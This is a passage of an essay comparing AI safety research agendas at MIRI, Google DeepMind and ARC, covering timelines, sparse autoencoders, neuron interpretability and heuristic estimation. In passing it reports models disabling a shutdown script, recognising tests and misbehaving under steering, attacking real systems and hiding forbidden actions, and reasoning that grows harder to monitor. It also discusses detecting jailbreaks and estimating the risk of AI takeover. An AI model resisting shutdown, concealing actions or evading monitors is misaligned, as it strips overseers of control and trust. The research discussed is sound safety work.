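Timelines played a part, though a smaller one than this might suggest. Bourgon wrote that MIRI "already had short timelines" and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some staff more pessimistic. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median expectation was that AGI was nine years away, arriving in about 2032. If their median in 2017 was around 2035, which fits what MIRI wrote then but is only a guess, the expected date had moved about three years earlier. The expected time remaining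 fell from about 18 years to nine, mostly because six years had passed.

A nine-year median also does not rule out technical research, since by Ord's formula a five-year project would keep more than half its value. MIRI's pessimism makes sense only alongside its belief that alignment is extremely hard. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than their colleagues, holding that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should first find ways to make people more intelligent. MIRI therefore turned to public advocacy in 2024 mainly because it judged that technical work could not succeed in the time left, though an unexpected political opportunity also helped.

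Lisa Thiergart had the same information but disagreed, and MIRI published her dissent as a footnote to Bourgon's post. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted the organization to move towards technical work that could support safety standards. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

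The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI explained that AI had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding. The decision was not due to lack of money, since MIRI ended the year with more than two years of reserves and cancelled its planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024).

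A commenter on the newsletter was puzzled that an organisation seeking a pause would give up research that needs the extra time. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. The person replying still considered the work good on balance. The reply suggests that the decision partly reflected doubts about the agenda itself, and that a longer deadline might not have saved the team.

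### After MIRI

Demski kept to the same agenda, on the advice of several people inside and outside MIRI. But taking part in MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. In August, Demski still had no source of funding except a new page for small donations.

Grants and donations later covered 2025 and 2026. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski (2026) reports two papers on when an agent can trust a modified version of itself, the question behind the Löbian obstacle. The first assumes that self-modification is a separate kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, and the agent has to estimate the chance. Demski calls this an incremental improvement and has greater hopes for *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat,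 who joined MIRI in 2017. Demski thinks the theory might help researchers define ideas such as agency and corrigibility in a way that still works when a system changes the concepts it uses to describe the world.

Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant now belong to a five-person team at the organisation Resolution. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will continue "in the spirit of" the MIRI team, recruit more experienced researchers soon and take on junior ones later. Agent foundations also has a small community. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, with room for about 35 people. ALTER (2024), a non-profit in Israel, reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, some of it by younger researchers.

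### Cut short, or given long enough?

The case that MIRI gave up on agent foundations too early is stronger for 2017 than for 2024. The agenda was MIRI's main focus for only about four years, and it lost that position right after the two years in which its strongest area earned the highest rating. For the next seven years it had a small team and competed for attention with a larger project that failed. If Soares is right that even 25 years would be fast for work that has to replace its basic concepts several times, eleven years was too short for a fair test.

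However, Bourgon wrote in 2024 that not much progress had been made, "including at MIRI", relative to what aligning smarter-than-human systems required. MIRI's strongest result is still logical induction, from 2016. MIRI's leaders knew the work well and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their loss of hope is some evidence against the agenda, even though they published no detailed assessment. The 25-year estimate also counts partly against the agenda, because work that needed that long was already unlikely to be finished in time on MIRI's 2017 timelines, unless AI systems could complete it.

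Although MIRI dropped the agent foundations agenda, one employee has since defended it. Answering donors' questions under MIRI's fundraising post (MIRI, 2025), the employee gave a personal view that the agenda had been a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. The same employee thought that a later research push, which the comment dates to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Deconfusion was supposed to influence how people discuss agency, but that influence does not show that the work helps anyone align an AI system. MIRI never said what the agenda would have to deliver, or by when, to count as a success.

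The directions begun in 2017 stopped being MIRI's main project because their founders lost confidence in them, and short timelines made the founders less patient. Agent foundations lost its place at MIRI because MIRI's leaders thought it could not produce results in time, but most of the known damage was a disrupted year and less secure funding. Its researchers continued the work after MIRI pivoted, and they had published enough for others to join them.

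## Google DeepMind's turn away from fully reverse-engineering neural networks

Unlike MIRI, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team chose a test for its main method and published the poor results in 2025. That December, it explained why it had also given up the method's larger aim, which was to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Its reasons mix evidence about methods with beliefs about how much time is left, but it gave enough detail for readers to mostly separate the two.

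Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a network to explain its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told Wiblin in July 2025 that a network is only partly a black box. Researchers can see its parameters, the billions of settings that training adjusts, and its activations, the intermediate results it computes for each prompt, but they don't know what most of these numbers mean. The ambitious aim was to understand them almost completely, so that someone could describe how a model gets from a prompt to an answer and be sure that no deception was involved.

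### Splitting activations into concepts

The obvious place to start reverse-engineering a network is the neuron, a unit that produces one activation. But early researchers found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Nick Cammarata, who took part in that research and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the most famous one in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). It was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

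A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do the untangling. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that are not:

**x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ**

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations the autoencoder has learned, and each f is a latent that gives the strength of that pattern for the current prompt. Training reduces the rebuilding error while penalising the use of many latents at once. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one concept. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

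Google DeepMind's team then made autoencoders its priority. According to an early progress update, its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and do basic science on them. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare the results with, so the team measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of latents. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little in the first half of 2024, because a better score did not show that the method had become more useful.

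### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reasoned that if autoencoders could help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test whether autoencoders could help detect when a user wants help doing harm, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into helping. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The more important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises not in the training set.

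The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on familiar kinds of prompt but to rely partly on accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a classifier that used only a few latents would be more likely to detect harmful intent itself, and so would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

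The team found instead that the linear probe generalized better than the latents. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team applied a linear probe to the activations rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoders were losing some of the relevant information.

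The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because they had helped improve the linear probe too. The team had used a latent that responded to question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and corrected this before the comparison. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe at this task, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

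The team would not have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups had reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. The team stopped giving autoencoders priority "for the moment" and kept them as a tool for exploring models and data.

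Later work supports the team's doubts about its 2024 measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding the right concepts.

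### Proxy tasks and two-week checks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a problem that matters for AGI going well and suits the skills of interpretability researchers, and then choosing a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress on that problem. For instance, future models may behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers can't study those models yet, but they can try to stop a current model from behaving differently when tested.

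Anthropic had recently used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests but had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make such steering easier.

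The team's rule is to try the simplest method first. For example, when some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, the team read the reasoning that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written. The model appeared confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers say that explaining single incidents like this is more tractable than proving that a whole model is aligned.

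Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends extending that period no more than once unless the researchers have found a proxy task. It accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. A researcher whose approach fails may try another on the same problem, and could do this every two weeks for a year without leaving the agenda. Changing approach in this way is much less disruptive than switching to another agenda.

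The post also gives an example that counts against its own advice. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activations that seemed to represent it. That finding suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak. The post says the project might have failed if they had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. It attributes the team's success partly to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most readers lack.

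### Evidence about methods and beliefs about time

The post gives reasons of three kinds for the pivot:

| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Simple probes and steering beat autoencoders when researchers already knew which concept they wanted | Methods |
| The rebuilding error shows no sign of going away | Methods |
| Networks compensate when a researcher disables one part, which muddies experiments | Methods |
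| Newer models reason at length and use tools, so there is far more computation to explain | Methods |
| Current models show behaviour, such as recognising tests, that researchers could previously only theorise about | New opportunities |
| Work should pay off within about ten years | Time, and preference for feedback |
| AGI within two to five years is likely enough to deserve particular attention | Time |

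The team says timelines are only part of the reason for its ten-year limit. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want frequent feedback, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and research without clear milestones is slow. Ten years would also be an oddly long limit for someone thinking only about short timelines, since on Kokotajlo's March forecast, a project that took ten years to produce useful results would keep only about a quarter of its value.

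The Google DeepMind team particularly values work that produces results within two to five years because it considers an early arrival of advanced AI the most important case to influence. It adds that current models are better stand-ins for the systems that would exist then than for later ones.

But the team could justify most of its pivot without short timelines. It says its skills transfer well to the new work, so ramp-up should be short. If ramp-up takes three months and the new work is 1.5 times as productive, switching pays off as long as AGI is more than nine months away, so someone who expected AGI in 2045 could make the same choice.

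Time matters especially to the decision to give up complete reverse-engineering, because much of the value would come only near the end. A description that covers 90% of a network cannot rule out deception in the other 10%. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment. Summarizing the July interview, Wiblin says the barriers are too great to finish "in time", before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. With fifty years available, the same barriers might be a reason to keep working on the problem.

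Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the shortage of time was a reason to pursue the ambitious aim. In a 2025 essay, he wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Nanda also worried that time was short, but Amodei was more hopeful about the methods.

### Newton, Darwin and the ten-year limit

The longest discussion under the post began with a comment by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that asking for a theory of change, and for results within ten years, steers people away from important science. He imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans they thought would work within ten years. He also expected such demands to create a sense of scarcity and tension, an effect that experiments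 on deadlines can test.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence on their own, because people remember them for succeeding and forget the researchers who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. Ngo's point that benefits are hard to foresee is stronger, and the field has more modest examples of it. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a different type of language model. The researchers who found them probably could not easily have predicted that benefit.

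The team's post had already addressed part of this objection. The team agreed that undirected research might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how much. But they argued that too many people were already doing such research because they enjoyed it, so the next researcher choosing an approach should probably be more pragmatic.

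Ngo's comment also made a broader complaint that much of the field no longer even tries to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, who worked on the autoencoder tests, replied that he wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really do think modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He said the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Ngo said he had mainly meant other work, such as evaluations and policy, but he still wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a solution works. He thought engineering fixes depend on luck and can do harm. Shah agreed that they might backfire, as almost any action might, but expected them to reduce the risk substantially overall.

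In this exchange, they disagreed about whether a collection of partial fixes can make AI safe, and neither relied on a date for AGI. Someone who thinks it can might join the pivot even if AGI were decades away, while a skeptic has little reason to join on any timeline.

Another commenter saw a problem with quick feedback, since methods that work on current models may stop working on later ones. One way to extract a secret from a model is to write the first words of its answer, but a smarter model might expect this. The commenter suggested building test models that know about the trick. Someone replied that this was a good way to study one narrow question, but doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial models would reveal much about real ones.

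Another commenter accepted that time might be too short for the real work but thought the answer was to get more time, and encouraged interpretability researchers to consider activism and policy, the direction MIRI had already taken.

A more recent critic argues in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that proxy tasks gradually change what researchers produce. Interpretability methods take more effort than watching what a model does, but have to beat that approach on the same score. The work that survives is whatever passes the test, even if it adds little understanding. One of the critic's examples is the natural language autoencoder from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries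 to rebuild the activations from it. The critic objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and that the first copy may invent things.

The method has nevertheless been useful. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods. Such checks make invented explanations less dangerous, but they do not produce the complete account the critic wants.

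### The neurons a year later

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence that made autoencoders seem necessary. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that led to the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination, but Cammarata now says that none do.

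He also returned to InceptionV1, the image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

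Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

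Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

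These findings make the decision to drop autoencoders look better. If neurons are mostly understandable as they are, the field spent years building tools for a problem that was much smaller than it seemed. But the findings also make the broader aim of understanding whole networks look less hopeless than it did in 2025.

Researchers are still a long way from fully reverse-engineering a neural network. Even if they knew what each neuron does, they would still have to explain how a very large number of neurons work together over thousands of steps of reasoning, which is one of the difficulties the DeepMind team listed.

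The team had asked people with ambitious methods to judge them by their performance on useful tasks, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, did this for neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model seem only to hide it. Autoencoders had shown much the same pattern in 2025. They were useful for discovering something unexpected, but worse than a simple classifier at detecting something already known.

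### Anthropic's change of priorities

Ten days after the two papers on neurons, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it too had moved away from trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This long-term agenda had historically been its main focus. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models are thinking.

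One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to supervise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out why, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time.

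This urgency differs from that created by a forecast that AGI will arrive in three years, because the incidents have already happened and investigating them would be no less useful if AGI came later. The urgency could still displace slow work, since new incidents may keep happening and each will seem more pressing than a project with no deadline. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months is also much shorter than the ten years Google DeepMind's team was willing to wait.

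Anthropic's decision shows that interpretability without complete understanding had become useful enough for a leading developer to want most of it now. The decision does not independently confirm that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, because the two teams knew each other's work well and Lindsey had commented on drafts of the DeepMind post.

### Whether the pivot was premature

Google DeepMind's team was right to change direction, and the 2026 findings do not show that it did so too early. The team had tested autoencoders, its main method, on a task where it expected them to do well, and a much simpler method beat them. Better evidence about neurons does not change that result. The team also kept the skills it would need to return to its earlier work, which Smith and colleagues had said they might do if somebody made significant progress on the core problems.

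The post's advice to the rest of the field is harder to defend. It recommends checking the work after two weeks and sets a higher standard for work on small or artificial models. Cammarata spent many months on neurons and circuits, partly in an old image model, before he had a result that anyone could use. A researcher who followed the advice strictly would probably have stopped before then. The field benefited because some people ignored the advice, although the post did not recommend it for everyone.

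Google DeepMind's pivot did limited damage to the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, because Goodfire took it up with better tools, including AI agents that can study large numbers of neurons. That might not have happened if every group had applied the same two-week test, or if only large companies had been able to fund the work.

The argument that the pivot was premature would be much stronger if someone used neurons to predict how a model would misbehave in an untested situation, and simpler methods failed to predict it. Fully reverse-engineering neural networks has better prospects than it had in 2025, but it has not yet beaten the simple methods that the team chose.

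## The Alignment Research Center's slow theoretical programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still wants the kind of complete account of a neural network that Google DeepMind's team stopped pursuing, although ARC would accept one that only a computer could use. It has worked on the underlying theory since 2021, and has continued even though its head, Paul Christiano, now thinks superintelligence could be a year away.

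### A camera and a burglar

ARC's first problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report things it knows but leaves out of its ordinary outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to predict camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera so that the footage looks fine, the model may predict normal footage even if it has registered the burglar. Rewarding the model for answers that people judge correct doesn't help, because people are looking at the same footage. The account calls the problem philosophically sensible but reports trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

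ARC hoped to solve the problem by explaining why a model's results look good. The footage usually looks fine because nobody has broken in, but on the day of the burglary it looks fine because of the tampering. A method that could distinguish these causes would detect the burglary without anyone having to see the burglar. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

It requires an exact definition of an explanation. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues looked for one in heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about what produces it but lack the certainty of a proof. The basic step is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

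### Counting prime factors

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer illustrates this by asking how many numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. The answer for numbers up to 1,000 is easy to check.

Among the first 20 numbers, eight have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (1, 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and 16). Anyone who treats these as a representative sample will estimate 40% for the whole range. The presumption of independence gives a different answer. With no reason to favour even or odd, assume that half of the unchecked numbers are even, and that the 20 checked ones reveal nothing about the other 980:

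**(8 + 980 × ½) ÷ 1,000 = 49.8%**

The true figure is 49.3%. A random sample of 20 numbers would typically miss by about 11 percentage points, though the first 20 are not a random sample.

The presumption can also fail badly. For square numbers, it would again suggest that half have an even number of prime factors, but all of them do, because each prime appears twice as often in the square as in its root. That short explanation corrects the estimate, and ARC works on the belief that some such explanation exists whenever a heuristic estimate goes badly wrong. Nobody has proved this, though Christiano considers it very likely.

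Tests sample only some of the situations an AI system could face, so a system that behaved well in every test might still misbehave in a situation that no test covered. Suppose it misbehaves only when three unrelated conditions hold, each true of one input in a million. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the failure once. Someone who had identified the conditions, and knew they were unrelated, could estimate each condition's probability from a few million inputs and multiply the three to get the probability of failure.

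### Competing with sampling

ARC spent several years studying what a good heuristic estimator would look like. Its papers included one on a formal notion of backdoors in machine learning models and another on a law of probability that heuristic estimators might obey.

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete goal, estimating a network's average output at least as well as sampling does. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) connects this goal to safety through a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for the inputs most likely to trigger it, and train the model to minimise the detector's average score on those inputs. Better estimates would let them train against failures too rare to turn up in a sample. Neyman wrote that the new goal had brought ARC's fastest theoretical progress since 2022.

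ARC's central conjecture is now the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of computation, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling. An estimator is mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", which later caused problems.

The new goal also let ARC divide its work among more people. Winer calls this part of the research "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can give each outside academic a different type of computation to study. The earlier search for a definition of explanation was much closer to what Soares calls serial work, and ARC spent several years on it before it had problems to give to outside researchers.

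### Beating sampling on random networks

The first strong result came in May 2026, for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For each layer, it tracks the average activations, how the activations vary together, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these quantities makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

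Wu and colleagues proved that when high precision is required and the network is wide enough, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and a restricted class of activation functions. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

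It did particularly well on rare events. With the compute needed to run about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always contain no such event.

Two corrections in the design came from the mathematical analysis, and without them the error stops shrinking as networks get wider and the advantage disappears. The basic technique came from the 2022 work on heuristic arguments, where Christiano and colleagues introduced it for a simpler kind of computation. Developing it into a method that beats the standard one took about four years, and might not have happened if ARC had dropped the subject in between.

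A week later, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reported methods competitive with sampling on several other random problems, including estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

All of these results concern random structures, whereas the networks people worry about are trained. Hilton's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the "base case". Hilton expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that good methods are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. The contest offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods on random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation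 Challenge is live* set a deadline of 17 October for the second phase, which used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

Winer lists five things that ARC's plan needs, one of them optional. Their state in June was very uneven:

| What the plan needs | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights | Better than sampling for some random networks |
| A way to find the structure that training adds and give it to the estimator | Not one non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
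| Methods for real-world data | Definite technical questions, with little work done on them |
| A definition of what to align the system to | The most neglected part, in Winer's opinion |
| Detection of results that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on the back burner, with no precise conjecture |

ARC started with the burglar problem, which is in the last row. Five years later, that problem is among the least developed, and ARC has made most of its measurable progress on the first row. Winer says that continued failure to find good small examples for the second row would be "a huge red flag".

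### A conjecture that an AI system refuted

ARC also tried to prove something stronger than the matching sampling principle. Averaging N random samples gives an expected squared error proportional to 1/N. Adding up these errors for every value of N gives a multiple of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than 1/N.

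The speedup would be tiny, but it would have given ARC a formal test to replace the vague word "mechanistic". AI systems are much better at searching for something that passes a formal test than at applying an informal idea. The test would have been imperfect even if the conjecture were true, because some non-mechanistic methods that choose their samples evenly also pass it.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) announced on 4 December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproves one formal version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to publish. The researchers checked the counterexample in Lean, and they consider it a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. The speedup still holds for several specific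 problems, and the matching sampling principle survives. ARC says its confidence in the overall agenda has fallen only slightly.

The work had taken about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call that a "strategic mistake", even given what they knew at the time. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC is now putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it can use more capable systems when they arrive.

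Short timelines have therefore pushed ARC to focus more on working out which conjectures are worth stating. This is the slow part of its programme, and it has always been the hardest to measure.

For ARC, the prospect of capable AI became a reason to write more, although urgency often discourages writing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hilton, who ran ARC while Christiano worked for the US government, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing."

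### Why work on this now?

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, passing up work he considered more urgent. He explained that ARC is a backup plan in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Allowing for smaller benefits too, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

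That is a 2% relative reduction in risk, equivalent to a 10% chance of removing a fifth of it. Christiano argues that few groups of ARC's size can expect to achieve even this much. The 10% already accounts for the possibility that AI arrives too soon, so discounting it again for short timelines would double-count that possibility.

The estimate is a personal judgement that depends heavily on one uncertain assumption. ARC hopes to find explanations by the same kind of automatic search that trains a network, which will work only if explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He made the estimate some months before he told Patel in November that there was roughly a 10% risk of takeover within a year. If only a year remains, ARC's chance of finishing is presumably well below 10%.

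Christiano himself raises one of the main arguments against the project, which is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but a takeover could still happen because companies apply them badly. In that case, another careful engineer at an AI company would help more than another theorist. He partly hedges against this possibility, since he also advises governments and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee.

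Others doubt that the plan would produce alignment even if the mathematics worked. One commenter objected that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and its circumstances, so nobody could determine it from the computation alone. Christiano replied to a similar question that ARC's method could estimate the chance that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it, though it would never show that a model is "trying" to take over. He said this chance should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, but acknowledged that the approach is far from foolproof, since a model might arrange things so that an investigation found nothing.

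### The complaint that nothing has paid off

An April 2026 assessment of AI safety concluded that the field had not already lost, but its author had become more pessimistic since 2024, partly because ambitious technical research had largely failed to deliver. The author's examples were ARC's programme, ambitious interpretability, singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how networks learn) and work on AI scientists that do not act as agents. Work continues on all four, but none "has really paid off in a massive way".

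This was accurate for ARC and still is. The May results came a month later, and no company can use them to make a trained model safer. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He guessed that properly explaining the small network inside a chess program would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

But the lack of a large success is weak evidence that the agendas were bad bets. If four independent agendas each had a 10% chance of succeeding, all four would fail about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), yet each could still be worth funding if the benefit of success were large enough. There is also still time for any of the four to succeed. The complaint is much stronger as its author used it, as advice against strategies that depend on one of these agendas succeeding soon.

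### Five years on one aim

ARC kept its aim but replaced its methods and intermediate goals, so whether it pivoted in 2025 depends on how broadly one defines an agenda. The visitor who described the burglar problem says ARC "shifted their agenda", but Winer traces the matching sampling principle to the older work on heuristic estimation, and the reuse of the 2022 technique supports that account. Most of what the researchers had learned remained useful, so they probably needed much less time to get up to speed than they would have in a new field.

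The programme also continued without its founder. ARC made its fastest progress in 2025, when Hilton was running it and Christiano was in government. This is one clear exception to Soares's argument that research programmes like this depend on one person's vision, and it shows that a theoretical agenda can survive its founder's departure if other people understand it well enough.

It is much harder to say whether staying was the right choice, because nobody knows what ARC's researchers would have achieved on quicker projects. ARC is easy to notice because it survived and had results to publish, while other small groups may have stayed with a theory just as long and found nothing. It also had advantages that many groups lack, including a founder with an unusually strong reputation and, for the May paper, funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

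Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027. MIRI never gave a comparable estimate for agent foundations. The most informative result would be a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on a small trained network with several layers. If ARC still can't produce one by then, despite concentrating on the problem and having far more capable AI systems to help, its researchers will have a good reason to leave the agenda, whatever they believe about timelines.

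## Twelve-week fellowships and the depth of research

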